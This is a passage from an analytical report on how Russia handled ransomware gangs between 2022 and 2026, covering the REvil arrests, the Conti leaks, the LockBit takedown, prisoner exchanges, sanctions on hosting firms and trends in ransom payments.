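On 14 January 2022, seven months after the Geneva summit, the FSB announced that it had broken up REvil. Officers searched 25 addresses in and around Moscow and St Petersburg and in Lipetsk, and detained 14 people. They seized 426 million rubles (about $5.5 million), $600,000, 500,000 euros and 20 expensive cars. According to Interfax's *FSB says it busted REvil cybergang at U.S. request*, the FSB said it had acted on an American request that included information about the gang's leader. The FSB claimed to have identified every member and said the group no longer existed. DW's *US 'welcomes' Russian arrests of REvil ransomware gang* reported that Russian television showed officers pushing suspects to the floor and collecting piles of cash.

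Recorded Future says this was the first time since gangs began renting out ransomware that Russia had openly acknowledged an American request to arrest Russians from a major group. That evening, an official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022) that one of the detained men was responsible for the Colonial attack. DarkSide had carried out that attack, but American officials believed the hacker had moved to REvil when DarkSide disappeared. The official did not ask for extradition and said the United States expected Russia to prosecute the men in its own courts.

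At the time of the arrests, Russia had about 100,000 troops near Ukraine. Hackers defaced Ukrainian government websites that same day, though Reuters' *Russia takes down REvil hacking group at U.S. request* (2022) found no indication that the arrests and the defacements were connected. Russia invaded on 24 February, just under six weeks later, and the expert talks ended when relations broke down after the invasion.

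### What happened to the defendants

Only eight of the 14 people detained in Russia came before a Moscow court, according to The Record, and disagreements among prosecutors repeatedly delayed the hearings. Recorded Future could not establish whether officers had arrested the other six or only searched their homes.

The charge was "illegal circulation of means of payment", which carries up to seven years in prison and usually applies to money laundering and stolen payment cards. Recorded Future notes that Russian prosecutors normally charge hackers under other articles of the criminal code, but this offence is much easier to prove. An extortion case would also have required evidence from the victims, most of them abroad, and American investigators were unlikely to keep sending it once the war began.

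In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg convicted four of the men. Artem Zayets received four and a half years, Aleksey Malozemov five, Ruslan Khansvyarov five and a half and Daniil Puzyrevsky six, according to The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. The court also found Puzyrevsky and Khansvyarov guilty of using and distributing malware, according to Dissent's *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court* (2024), which relied on a translation of the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

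The other four, Andrey Bessonov, Mikhail Golovachuk, Roman Muromsky and Dmitry Korotayev, pleaded guilty to malware offences and to carding, the trade in stolen payment cards. Their carding ran from October 2015 to January 2022, according to a report by the state news agency TASS relayed in *Four REvil ransomware members released after time served on carding charges* (Dissent, 2025). A St Petersburg court sentenced each of them to five years on 23 June 2025. It released them at once because of the time they had already spent in detention, according to *Four REvil Hackers Freed After Time Served in Russian Custody* (Stahie, 2025).

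CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* says most of these four defendants' victims were American, so the court did punish crimes against foreigners. But neither group of defendants faced an extortion charge, the crime the Americans had complained about. If the Colonial hacker was among the eight, a Russian court convicted him of a crime other than extortion.

### Why Russia made the arrests

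The White House official attributed the arrests to Biden's "commitment to diplomacy" and said that, in the American view, they had nothing to do with Ukraine. The administration had an interest in crediting the talks, since Biden had told the public to judge them by this kind of result. It also had reason to deny a link to Ukraine, because it did not want to owe Moscow anything there. Still, the Americans had passed on information about particular people, and Russia arrested at least one man they wanted. The prosecutions also continued for more than three years after the invasion, when Moscow had little to gain from them in Washington.

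If Russia had changed its policy, attacks should have fallen, but the evidence that they did is mixed and mostly predates the arrests. In October 2021 the White House official cited Kevin Mandia, head of the security company FireEye, who had noticed a lull in attacks by some of the most damaging groups. The official declined to guess at the cause. The same month Jen Easterly, who ran the US government's cybersecurity agency, said she had "not seen any significant, material changes". Any lull could have come from the attack on REvil's servers as easily as from an order in Moscow. A year later, The Record's *White House aims to 'redouble' global push against ransomware* quoted a US official as saying that "ransomware attacks continue".

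Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy" on the day they happened. He thought Russia was showing the Americans what help they would lose if they imposed severe sanctions over Ukraine. The timing and the television footage fit this well, as do the other arrests of those weeks. On 22 January the FSB detained Andrey Novak, an alleged administrator of a huge shop for stolen card data, whom the United States had wanted since 2018. In early February the interior ministry closed at least four more criminal websites. But no Russian document or official has confirmed this motive, and Biden's deadline could also explain why Moscow acted that winter.

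The FSB may also have picked people it could spare. REvil's servers had already been hacked, and its leaders were in hiding. Novak's shop had announced its retirement ten days before his arrest, and the FSB detained him on the day the shop was due to close. Polyanin, whom US prosecutors had publicly named in November, was not among the eight REvil defendants, and Yakubets remained free. Recorded Future adds that a few well-publicized arrests would help Moscow deny its ties to other hackers. But the arrest of a man whom the Americans blamed for the Colonial attack was valuable, at least to them. He may still have been expendable to Moscow, because the attack had caused the Russian government a great deal of trouble.

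Russia probably wanted to show what it could offer and chose hackers it could easily spare. Real cooperation might have followed, but the war began before anyone could find out. The arrest of Sachkov and the continued safety of Evil Corp suggest that any cooperation would have been narrow.

The raids are stronger evidence of Russia's ability to act than of its intentions. The FSB found the suspects, searched 25 addresses and seized millions of dollars in a single operation, so inability does not explain why REvil had operated freely for more than two years. At most, the FSB had lacked some of the names, which the Americans had been supplying since the summer. If Alperovitch is right, the arrests gave Moscow another reason to tolerate hackers, because a government can offer to arrest criminals only if some are still at large.

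## War, leaked chats and action against the gangs, 2022 to 2024

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it could hope to win something from Washington by arresting a few hackers. Afterwards it had little to gain from such arrests, because the Americans had imposed severe sanctions and the expert talks were over. Ransomware attacks on Western companies now also hurt countries that were arming Ukraine, so Moscow had less reason to object to them.

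The war also changed what the Russian state wanted from hackers. Recorded Future followed criminal forums for the first six months of the war and found that state hackers were using more malware of the kind sold there. Such malware is cheap and makes state hackers look like ordinary criminals. One group, which Ukraine's computer emergency team tentatively linked to Russian military intelligence, used DarkCrystal, a program sold on the forums, probably against targets that included Ukrainian telecommunications companies.

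State hackers had also disguised themselves as criminals shortly before the invasion. In January 2022 they attacked Ukrainian organizations with WhisperGate, a program that looked like ransomware but destroyed the victim's data. According to Ukrainian analysts, its makers modelled it on an older program whose ransom note displayed Ukraine's coat of arms, so that a pro-Ukrainian group would get the blame.

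Self-described volunteers also joined in. A group called Killnet had advertised a botnet on its website, and by early March it was claiming attacks on Russia's enemies. In July it knocked the US Congress's legislative website offline for about 90 minutes. Recorded Future thought Killnet mainly wanted notoriety. The security company Mandiant linked a similar group, Xaknet, to Russian military intelligence because Xaknet published material that the agency's hackers had apparently stolen.

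Ransomware gangs seem to have done less for the war effort. The Council on Foreign Relations remarked on the lack of major ransomware attacks in Ukraine early in the war. One likely reason is that a company under bombardment is unlikely to pay a ransom. The Russian state may have used the gangs in other ways. According to Recorded Future's *Ransomware as a State-Sponsored Weapon*, German media reported in 2025 that Russian military intelligence had worked with ransomware operators to steal data from German military contractors.

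Some of the largest gangs publicly declined to take sides. LockBit said that its members were "all apolitical" and that "it is just business". ALPHV criticized Conti, the one major gang that had declared for Russia.

### The Conti leaks

On 25 February Conti's leaders announced their "full support of the Russian government" and threatened the critical infrastructure of its enemies. They soon softened the statement, saying that they did not ally with any government and condemned the war, but would retaliate if the West attacked infrastructure in Russia or Russian-speaking regions.

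Despite the retreat, a Ukrainian security researcher began publishing the gang's internal chats on 27 February, and later added passwords and source code. *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (Nershi and Grossman, 2022) reports that a Ukrainian member of the gang had given the researcher the files, which contained more than 60,000 messages. The messages are probably genuine, because KELA (2022) found that they partly overlapped with chats that someone else leaked under the name of Trickbot, a closely related gang.

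The chats show a business of 65 to 100 people. Coders earned $1,000 to $2,500 a month, and recruiters typically did not tell applicants that the work was illegal. Few employees would have known about any contact with the state. The evidence for it comes mostly from a handful of managers, above all the boss, who called himself Stern, and a mid-level manager called Mango.

The best-known passage concerns Bellingcat, which had identified the FSB officers who followed the opposition politician Alexei Navalny around the time of his poisoning. On 9 April 2021 Mango and a colleague, Johnyboy77, discussed Bellingcat's files on Navalny, according to Rapid7 (2022). One message read only "navalni FSB". A later one, as translated in ISH's *A show of support for Russia's government exposes data*, was a reminder about Navalny because "the chief" was waiting for details.

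Nershi and Grossman read these exchanges as an FSB request. They write that Stern and Mango agreed to it because they were "patriots", and that Conti later handed over stolen documents. The messages that the security companies quote are less clear. They don't show who made the request, and the chief could have been an FSB officer or Stern. The Intercept (2022) provides some support from outside the chats. It reported that Bellingcat had received a tip that a crime group had hacked one of its contributors on FSB orders.

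Early readings of the files also differed widely on Conti's finances. Rapid7 wrote that the gang's main bitcoin address contained over $2 billion. ISH wrote that the address had accumulated $2.7 billion since April 2017, about three years before Conti first appeared. Nershi and Grossman cite an estimate of $180 million for the gang's income in 2021.

In a less famous exchange, a government source told Stern that Russian police had reopened a case against the gang at the request of the United States. The source said nobody would investigate seriously, but advised Stern to lie low for at least ten days. If this was true, the American request led to a nominal case and a warning to the suspect, much as Milan Patel of the FBI had complained about earlier requests. But the source had good reason to exaggerate how well the gang was protected.

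Conti's leaders also heard about the work of Cozy Bear, a hacking group within Russia's foreign intelligence service. They discussed a payment from an outside "partner" who may have been part of the government. Burgess (2022), in *Leaked Ransomware Docs Show Conti Helping Putin From the Shadows*, thought the gang's ties to the intelligence services looked loose. On this evidence, the state usually tolerated Conti, though an occasional favour amounted to co-optation.

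### The Trickbot designations

In February 2023 the United States and Britain sanctioned seven alleged members of Trickbot, and in September they sanctioned eleven more. Trickbot began as malware for stealing banking details and grew into a large botnet that Conti and other gangs used to deliver ransomware. The US Treasury said that current members were associated with Russian intelligence services, and that the group's preparations in 2020 had aligned it with Russian state objectives. British officials thought it highly likely that key members had links to those services, and likely that they had received tasks from them.

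These claims are vaguer than the American ones about Maksim Yakubets's work for the FSB. Two groups can be "aligned" without either instructing the other, and the governments published little of their evidence. But outsiders could use the leaked chats to check part of the account, which they could not do with Evil Corp. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* later concluded from leaked chats and investigative reporting that senior gang figures often maintained relationships with Russian intelligence.

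The first seven included Vitaly Kovalev, who had worked with Yakubets and Evgeniy Bogachev more than a decade earlier. The Treasury called him a senior figure but did not identify him as Stern. An anonymous leaker later did, and German police confirmed it, according to ITPro. So the two governments had sanctioned the gang's boss, apparently without knowing it, or at least without saying so.

### Attacks before elections

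The choice of victims might show whether Moscow steered the gangs more broadly. Nershi and Grossman compiled a list of 4,194 victims of 55 ransomware groups from May 2019 through April 2022, using the websites where gangs name their victims. Eight of the groups were based in Russia and accounted for 1,910 of the victims. The other 47 were based elsewhere or had no known origin.

The election study covers the six countries with the most victims: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. All but Britain held a national election during the study period. Nershi and Grossman counted the attacks in each country on each day, then tested whether attacks increased in the months before an election. They allowed for differences between countries and between calendar months.

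Attacks by Russia-based groups rose by about 0.27 a day in the last month, or roughly one extra attack every four days. The paper describes this as a 26.6 percent higher chance of an attack on a given day, but the figure comes from a model that counts attacks rather than estimating their probability. When Nershi and Grossman measured whether a country suffered at least one attack on a given day, the probability rose by about 7 percentage points in the last month and 10 over the last two months.

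They found no statistically significant rise among the other groups. This matters because victims might pay faster just before an election, which would tempt any gang, Russian or not. But in the last month before an election, the estimated rise for the other groups was 0.21 attacks a day, not far below the 0.27 for the Russian groups, though the true figure could be zero. The results for that month don't establish that the two kinds of group behaved differently. The contrast is clearer over two and three months, especially in the yes-or-no version. Some of the groups of unknown origin may also have been Russian, which would blur the comparison.

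Five elections is also a very small sample, and one was Italy's presidential election, in which members of parliament and regional delegates vote rather than the public. More than half of the victims were in the United States, so the months before the American election of November 2020 probably account for much of the result. Anything else that made Russian gangs more active in America that autumn would look like an effect of the election.

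Nershi and Grossman tested possible motives for the attacks by looking at the victims. Attacks on government bodies, which run elections, rose only slightly. Attacks on media, finance, energy and utilities, which someone hoping to cause chaos might target, fell over the three months. Most of the increase was in attacks on other kinds of victims. Nershi and Grossman do not claim that the Kremlin ordered the attacks.

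Nershi and Grossman suggest that some hackers break into Western networks for the Russian state before an election, then reuse the same methods to make money for themselves. The timing of the attacks would then reflect what the state wanted, even if nobody ordered a ransomware gang to attack. However, the study has no direct evidence that the same people did both, and crime unconnected to the state could also explain more attacks on ordinary businesses. Nershi and Grossman had also predicted that state support would let Russia-based groups attack richer companies, but found no sign of this.

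One of their examples shows that an attack's timing can reveal little about its motive. In 2019 a ransomware group had access to government servers in Louisiana for four months but waited until six days before a state election to attack. The hackers may have wanted to disrupt the vote, or they may have thought officials would pay quickest that week.

A summary of a later version, Stanford Internet Observatory's *New Paper*, adds two findings from after the invasion. Companies that had left Russia or suspended business there were more likely to be attacked, perhaps in revenge. Daily attacks also fell, possibly because the state had enlisted ransomware operators against Ukraine. But the data end about nine weeks after the invasion. Companies that publicly left Russia were often large and rich, so they would have attracted gangs anyway, and quarrels between Russian and Ukrainian hackers could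 also explain the fall in attacks.

### The officer who sold protection

The case against the card-fraud sites that the interior ministry closed in February 2022 led to the unusual trial of an FSB major, Grigory Tsaregorodtsev. Police had arrested six men in the Perm region over shops that sold stolen American card data, including one called Trump's Dumps. The FBI had contacted Russian police about the scheme, according to The Record's *Ex-FSB officer sentenced to 9 years in prison for helping Russian hackers*. Tsaregorodtsev, who ran a counterintelligence department in Perm, had protected the men and taken $1.7 million from them. His lawyers later argued that he had committed only fraud.

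Accounts differ on who proposed the deal. Sherman (2024), in *Take the bribe but watch your back*, writes that Tsaregorodtsev discovered the hackers in 2016 and approached them for a bribe. Krebs on Security (2024) describes the hackers as looking for a "roof", Russian slang for a corrupt official who keeps the police away.

After the arrests, Tsaregorodtsev reportedly assured the hackers that he could have the case transferred and they would soon be free. His interest in the case made FSB internal investigators suspicious. When he failed to free the hackers, four of them told the authorities about him. Investigators seized about $154,000 in cash and 100 gold bars. In April 2024 a court in Perm sentenced him to nine years in a penal colony. Two of the hackers received prison terms of up to four years, while the four who had cooperated got probation or correctional labour.

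Sherman argues that jailing Tsaregorodtsev, an FSB officer, for sheltering hackers protected the practice of sheltering them. Hackers will pay the FSB only if they think its protection works, and Tsaregorodtsev had taken hackers' money and then failed to stop another agency from arresting them. If he had gone unpunished, other hackers might have decided that the FSB's promises were worthless.

He was also easy to sacrifice. He worked far from Moscow, had no known part in any political operation and lacked the kind of family connection that protected Yakubets. Sherman contrasts his case with that of the Lurk gang. Its leader, Konstantin Kozlovsky, was sentenced to 14 years in prison in February 2022, but the authorities did not publicly pursue the FSB officers he accused.

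The sentence may also have helped the FSB's leaders control their own staff. An officer who sells protection privately keeps the money and may shelter hackers whom his superiors would rather arrest or recruit. The case gave other officers reason to hesitate before making such deals on their own, but their superiors could still decide to leave a useful hacker alone.

Sherman concedes that outsiders can't know exactly what happened. Most of the shops' customers were Russians hiding purchases from financial regulators, so Moscow had a domestic reason to close them. Rivalry between the interior ministry and the FSB could also explain much of it, and an ordinary bribery prosecution might have led to the same prison sentence. The case is weak evidence of a wider crackdown, because Russia has very rarely jailed an officer along with the hackers he protected.

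### The operation against LockBit

Western agencies had little prospect of help from Moscow, so they attacked the parts of the gangs' business they could reach from abroad. They had some practice from September 2020, when the US National Security Agency took control of the Trickbot botnet, told infected computers to disconnect from the gang's servers, and added millions of fake victims to the gang's database. Krebs on Security found in the leaked Conti chats that the leaders noticed within hours. The damage didn't last, and Conti, which regularly used Trickbot, went on to have its $180 million year.

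The operation against LockBit, then probably the most active ransomware group in the world, also attacked its reputation. A gang like LockBit depends on trust between people who have never met. Affiliates have to trust the developers to pay them their share and keep their identities secret, and victims have to trust the gang to delete their stolen data if they pay. Even when Russian police protect a hacker from an American prison, they can't make other criminals trust him. A Ukrainian insider had already leaked Conti's secrets, and in 2021 a disgruntled affiliate had posted its attack manual online, according to Trellix.

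In February 2024 the NCA, the FBI and police from several other countries seized LockBit's servers. They took over the site where the gang published stolen data and used it to publish information about the gang. Affiliates who logged in to LockBit's control panel found a message telling them that the police had details of their attacks and chats. The NCA also said it had found data from victims who had paid, which meant that LockBit had not always deleted data as promised and gave companies a good reason to refuse to pay.

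In May, Britain, the United States and Australia named LockBit's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and sanctioned him. The leader had been so sure of his anonymity that he offered $10 million to anyone who could discover his name. The man behind the leader's account denied that he was Khoroshev. US prosecutors charged Khoroshev and said he usually kept 20 percent of each ransom. Because of that share, an American victim who paid any LockBit affiliate now risked breaking the sanctions. Evil Corp had used LockBit's software as a disguise to get around the sanctions against it, and that disguise was now much less useful.

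Prosecutors also said that after the February seizure, Khoroshev contacted law enforcement and offered his services in exchange for the names of his competitors. If so, affiliates had good reason to worry about what else he might offer the authorities.

LockBit was back online within a week and began listing victims on a new site. Its leader said the police had got in because he had neglected to update some software. But in May the NCA reported that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and that the remaining ones appeared to be less skilled, though the agency was again assessing its own work. The affiliates who left had not necessarily given up crime, and some moved to competitors such as RansomHub, which had appeared in the same month as the seizure.

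The operation badly damaged LockBit but did less to reduce the number of people willing to carry out attacks. Western police still could not arrest those in Russia, including Khoroshev. In May 2024 police in Europe and North America also began Operation Endgame, a longer campaign against the botnets and services that many gangs shared.

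## Selective arrests, prisoner exchanges and sanctions on hosting firms, 2025 to 2026

Russian police made arrests of their own soon after Western police acted in Operation Endgame, so some of the operation's pressure reached people in Russia. In October 2025 Recorded Future argued that these arrests were part of Russia's shift, since 2023, from passively tolerating its hackers to actively managing them. It said the authorities arrested some hackers, staged some of the arrests for publicity, and kept protecting those who were useful to the state. If that is right, a foreign government that presses Moscow will get arrests, but Moscow will choose whom to arrest.

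### Whom Russia arrested and whom it left alone

Endgame first targeted loaders, programs that get into a computer and then install other malware, such as ransomware. European police announced the first raids in May 2024, later targeted other services that gangs depend on, and carried out a second large round of raids in May 2025. They also published videos aimed at particular suspects, hoping to frighten some of them into giving information.

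In September 2024 American and European authorities seized servers and cryptocurrency belonging to three money laundering services, Cryptex, PM2BTC and UAPS. A Russian named Sergei Ivanov ran all three, and the US government alleges that they laundered more than $1 billion. About a week later Russia's Investigative Committee, a federal agency that handles serious crimes, said it had detained nearly 100 people connected with Cryptex and UAPS and seized $16 million in rubles. Ivanov was still in pre-trial detention that December.

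In April 2025 Russian police arrested the chief executive and a co-founder of Aeza Group, a bulletproof hosting firm. They were accused of hosting BlackSprut, an online drug market that had advertised on billboards in Moscow. Aeza had also been useful to the state by hosting part of Doppelgänger, a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign. Its headquarters were in the former Wagner Centre.

The leaders of Trickbot and Conti fared much better. In May 2025 German police announced that four alleged members were on the European Union's most-wanted list. They included Vitaly Kovalev, whom the police call Stern, and Mikhail Tsarev, whom they identify as Mango, the manager who had discussed Bellingcat's Navalny files. Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of the four when it published its report. Russian media reported the arrest of a lesser member, Fyodor Andreev, in July 2024, two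 months after Germany named him. Another lesser member told a colleague that September that he had been released from custody.

Russian police could probably find Kovalev easily. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026), which sanctioned him, gives an address for him in St Petersburg, including the flat number. The Hacker News reported an estimate by Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, that wallets tied to Stern had received more than $300 million, and that this was only his personal share of the ransoms.

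### Is this management?

Recorded Future attributes the difference to what each group could offer the state. Ivanov's services only moved money, while Conti members had information. In leaked chats, a senior member called Professor provided a list for military intelligence to review and said contacts in the foreign intelligence service wanted material on COVID-19. In July 2020 the gang broke into Academi, the American military contractor formerly known as Blackwater, and the Russian government apparently received some of the files.

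Bribery could explain much of the same evidence. Recorded Future thinks Russian hackers most likely pay the security services for protection, and it acknowledges that its framework does not account for bribes. Professor described his intelligence contacts as "paying", which could mean they paid him for information or he paid them to stay out of prison. A gang whose boss took $300 million could also afford a lot of protection, even if it had no secrets to offer.

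Harm inside Russia better explains the Aeza arrests. Selling drugs to Russians breaks the old rule against Russian victims, and after Aeza became involved in that, its usefulness to the state in helping with disinformation did not protect its managers from arrest. The Cryptex case fits less well because most of the known harm was abroad, though an unlicensed money business run from Russia may also have annoyed Russian regulators.

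Rivalry between agencies could also matter, and Ivanov may have had no friend in the right one. The Investigative Committee led the Cryptex case, rather than the FSB or the interior ministry. Some Conti members believed that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware, but that the police and the Investigative Committee were on the Americans' side.

Recorded Future emphasizes the speed of the Cryptex arrests. Nobody can build a case against some 100 people in several regions in a week, so investigators must have been watching the group beforehand. Recorded Future concludes that Moscow kept the case ready as leverage and used it when foreign pressure rose. But an ordinary investigation would have looked much the same. Once the Americans had seized the servers, Russian detectives already working on the case would have had to act before the suspects destroyed evidence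 or left the country.

The claim that Russia changed course in 2023 is the weakest part of the argument. The FSB had arrested some card thieves and spared others long before that, and the televised raids on REvil in January 2022 were as staged as anything since. Recorded Future also wrongly says the courts gave REvil members suspended sentences, when all eight defendants received prison terms of more than four years.

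Hackers seem to think the rules now cover more countries. Since May 2024, according to Recorded Future, ransomware operators have forbidden attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, as well as on former Soviet states. Moscow may have ordered this, or hackers may be guessing at what would please it. The ban works poorly. According to the same report, extortion sites listed 100 victims in India in 2024, more than in any other Asian country.

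Russian agencies can find and arrest hackers when they want to, and well-connected gang leaders have stayed free through two years of Operation Endgame. This evidence falls short of proving active management, because nobody has shown that one office in Moscow decides who is protected. Several agencies and politicians, each with its own favourites and its own price, could produce the same pattern. Recorded Future calls the arrests and releases "indicators, not dispositive proof" of what the state wants, and its headline claim should be equally cautious.

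The difference may not matter much to a hacker. When police arrested someone connected to REvil in November 2023, members of the Black Basta gang wiped the wallets and data they had shared with him. One forum user expected Russia to put the suspects named in Operation Endgame to work in "a golden cage with a collar".

### Hackers in prisoner exchanges

Russia sometimes also gets back hackers arrested abroad. In August 2024 it recovered Roman Seleznev, the dealer in stolen card data arrested in the Maldives, and Vladislav Klyushin, whose group made $93 million trading shares on confidential information it had stolen from companies. They were part of a large exchange in which Russia and Belarus freed 16 people, including the American reporter Evan Gershkovich and several Russian opposition politicians. Russia also got back Vadim Krasikov, who was serving a life sentence in Germany for the Berlin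 murder that Bellingcat has linked to Evil Corp's protector, Eduard Benderskiy.

Krasikov was probably the prisoner Putin wanted most, so this exchange reveals little about what Russia would give up to get a hacker back. In a simpler swap in February 2025, Russia released Marc Fogel, an American schoolteacher imprisoned for bringing medical marijuana into the country, and the United States released Alexander Vinnik, who had pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy involving his cryptocurrency exchange. After Vinnik returned, Russia dropped its own criminal case against him and let him go, so the case was probably little more than a way to get him back.

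None of the three men was an ordinary affiliate. Recorded Future thinks Moscow wanted Klyushin because his company had contracts with the Kremlin and one of his co-defendants was a military intelligence officer involved in the 2016 hack of the Democratic National Committee. Seleznev's father was a member of parliament. Vinnik's value is less obvious, but he would know things about his customers that the Russian state might want to keep from the Americans.

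The exchanges show only that Moscow wanted these particular men more than the prisoners it gave up, not that it values hackers highly. It loses almost nothing by releasing a foreign teacher from prison, since it can arrest another foreigner later. The men's family ties, contracts and secrets may have mattered more than their computer skills.

Exchanges still weaken the threat of arrest abroad, one of the few threats Western governments can make against a sheltered hacker. Seleznev served about ten years of a 27-year sentence before he was exchanged. A hacker with good connections can now hope that an exchange would shorten an American prison sentence, though one without them has much less reason to. Convicted hackers are also among the few things Western governments have that Moscow will trade for. That could tempt those governments to arrest more Russian hackers, and tempt Moscow to arrest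 more foreigners.

### Sanctions on the suppliers

In 2025, Western governments turned to sanctions on the firms that rent servers to cybercriminal gangs, because a gang can quickly change its name but still needs servers. These firms are also easier to reach from abroad than the gangs, since they buy equipment, internet addresses and data centre space from foreign companies.

Sanctions on hosting firms began early in 2025 with Zservers, a Russian bulletproof host. Several hackers wrote that the service had "died", but Recorded Future found its website still running that autumn. On 1 July the United States sanctioned Aeza, two affiliated companies and four of its leaders, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*. Britain sanctioned Aeza in September.

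Aeza's customers had been leaving since the Russian arrests in April. They complained of server outages and frozen payouts, and competitors offered "refugee services" to win them over. After the United States sanctioned Aeza, it moved some of its infrastructure to a Serbian provider and to Hypercore, a British company, and kept taking payments through Russian systems that American sanctions did not stop. Another host, Stark Industries, seems to have learned from press reports that sanctions were coming and moved some of its infrastructure to a Moscow firm in advance.

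In November 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Media Land, a hosting firm in St Petersburg. TechRadar's *Another bulletproof hosting service has been locked down by global law forces* reported that the same action targeted Aeza again, along with Hypercore. The governments had followed Aeza to this new supplier within months. They were slower with Evil Corp, which kept collecting ransoms for years by changing its name.

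American prosecutors secretly charged Media Land's owner, Alexander Volosovik, and two colleagues in December 2024 and made the charges public only on 14 July 2026. Prosecutors often keep charges secret in the hope that a suspect will travel, but these three already had warning from the sanctions of November 2025. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*, criminal groups used the firm's servers against 42 victims in 21 states, who lost more than $62 million. The Record's *US unseals indictment against alleged operators of Russian bulletproof hosting service* reports 44 victims in the indictment and adds that Moscow had recently warned Russians not to travel to countries that regularly send suspects to the United States.

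The State Department also offered up to $10 million for information about the defendants' links to foreign governments and any government-linked use of their servers. The published charges describe a criminal business and do not allege that the Russian state used it.

The day before the charges became public, the US Treasury had sanctioned First VPN, a service that hid its customers' locations by routing their internet traffic through its own servers. *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* says the firm had advertised on criminal forums since 2014 and promised to keep no records of its users. European police, with help from the FBI, had already taken down its website in May. The firm's administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi, is Ukrainian, and a man sanctioned with him for selling tools that disguise malware is Belarusian. A gang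 under Russian protection may therefore depend on people who lack that protection.

The European Union and Britain acted together that same day, 13 July 2026. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes the EU's measures as its largest package of cyber sanctions, covering nine people and four organizations. The list includes Kovalev, Volosovik, Media Land and its sister company ML.Cloud. According to the EU, ML.Cloud is registered in Riga, inside the Union, where authorities can enforce an asset freeze.

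Britain named 24 people and organizations, though ten of the people worked for Rybar, a media company accused of spreading false stories about Ukraine. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that Russian intelligence agencies had criminals collect information to support the war. It adds that Russia spied around the world using passwords stolen with Lumma, a data-stealing program that its developers rent to other criminals. If so, the state had a direct reason to leave Lumma's developers alone. But Britain did not explain how the intelligence services got the passwords, which they could have demanded from the developers or bought like any other customer.

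The package also covered a closer arrangement between the state and hackers. The EU says a military intelligence officer, Evgeniy Bashev, owned a company called Impuls, which supplied servers and payments for his unit's hacking and connected the unit with outside hackers. The unit was behind the WhisperGate attacks on Ukraine. Bashev works for the state, so only the outsiders who worked through his company are examples of co-optation.

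Later in 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned A7, a Russian payments network that Iran and cybercriminals also used. The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor's Russia-linked A7 payment network* reports A7's claim that its yearly business was equal to about 13 percent of Russia's foreign trade. The Russian bank Promsvyazbank helped create the network in late 2024, months after the Cryptex arrests. Moscow could easily give up Cryptex, but it needs A7 to pay for imports while its banks are under sanctions. The government therefore has strong reasons to protect a network that cybercriminals also use to move their money.

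### Ransom payments and attacks

The payments to ransomware gangs that Chainalysis can trace reached $1.25 billion in 2023 and then fell by more than a quarter. The table gives its latest reported figures. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* is the source for the share of victims who paid.

| Year | Traced ransom payments | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 72.2% |
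| 2024 | $892 million, first published as $813 million | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million, expected to reach about $900 million | 28.8% |

The share in 2022 was 78.9 percent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*, the total paid in 2025 was somewhat below the totals for 2020 and 2021, the year Biden raised ransomware with Putin. Payments had peaked in 2023.

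The 8 percent fall in ransomware payments in 2025 may not be real. It compares the first count for 2025 with a count for 2024 that had already grown by $79 million as Chainalysis identified more payments. The first counts were almost the same, at $813 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* says Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach $900 million, which would be slightly higher than the 2024 total.

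Meanwhile the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50 percent. Income also depends on the share of victims who pay and the size of the average payment. Chainalysis's figure for the share who pay fell from 63.8 to 28.8 percent. If that share applies to the claimed attacks, about a third fewer victims paid, and the average payment must have grown by roughly a third for income to fall by only 8 percent. The median payment grew much more, from $12,738 to $59,556, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. This is probably because many of the smallest payments disappeared.

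But claimed attacks are a poor measure of real ones. Gangs mostly name the victims who refuse to pay, so when more victims refuse, the lists grow even if the number of attacks doesn't. Some entries are also fake. When a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 appeared in January 2025, other groups had already claimed 56 of its first 64 victims. Recycled names make attacks look more common and payment look rarer, so part of the sudden drop in Chainalysis's payment share may come from flaws in the lists.

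Other counts of how many victims pay differ, mainly because they cover different victims. Coveware, which negotiates with gangs for victims, found that 28 percent of its clients paid in early 2024 and 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025, after a six-year decline (Paganini, 2025, *Ransomware payments hit record low*). Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports another record low in the second quarter of 2026. When thieves had stolen data but not locked it, 15 percent paid.

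*State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security software company Sophos, found hardly any decline in payments. Among organizations whose data the attackers had encrypted, 48 percent paid, close to the average of the previous four years. These results could both be right if victims whose files are locked pay about as often as before, while more of the others, who have working copies or have only had data stolen, now refuse. If so, fear of breaking sanctions has done little to deter the victims in the most trouble.

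The number of gangs has grown while their average size has probably shrunk. Chainalysis counted 85 active extortion groups in 2025. Recorded Future found 34 new extortion websites in the last eight months of 2024 and 60 in the first nine months of 2025. Many of the newcomers use leaked code from older gangs such as LockBit, which makes starting a gang easier. RansomHub, which had taken in some of LockBit's affiliates, went offline in April 2025, and some of its people probably moved to another group, Qilin.

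### How much credit sanctions deserve

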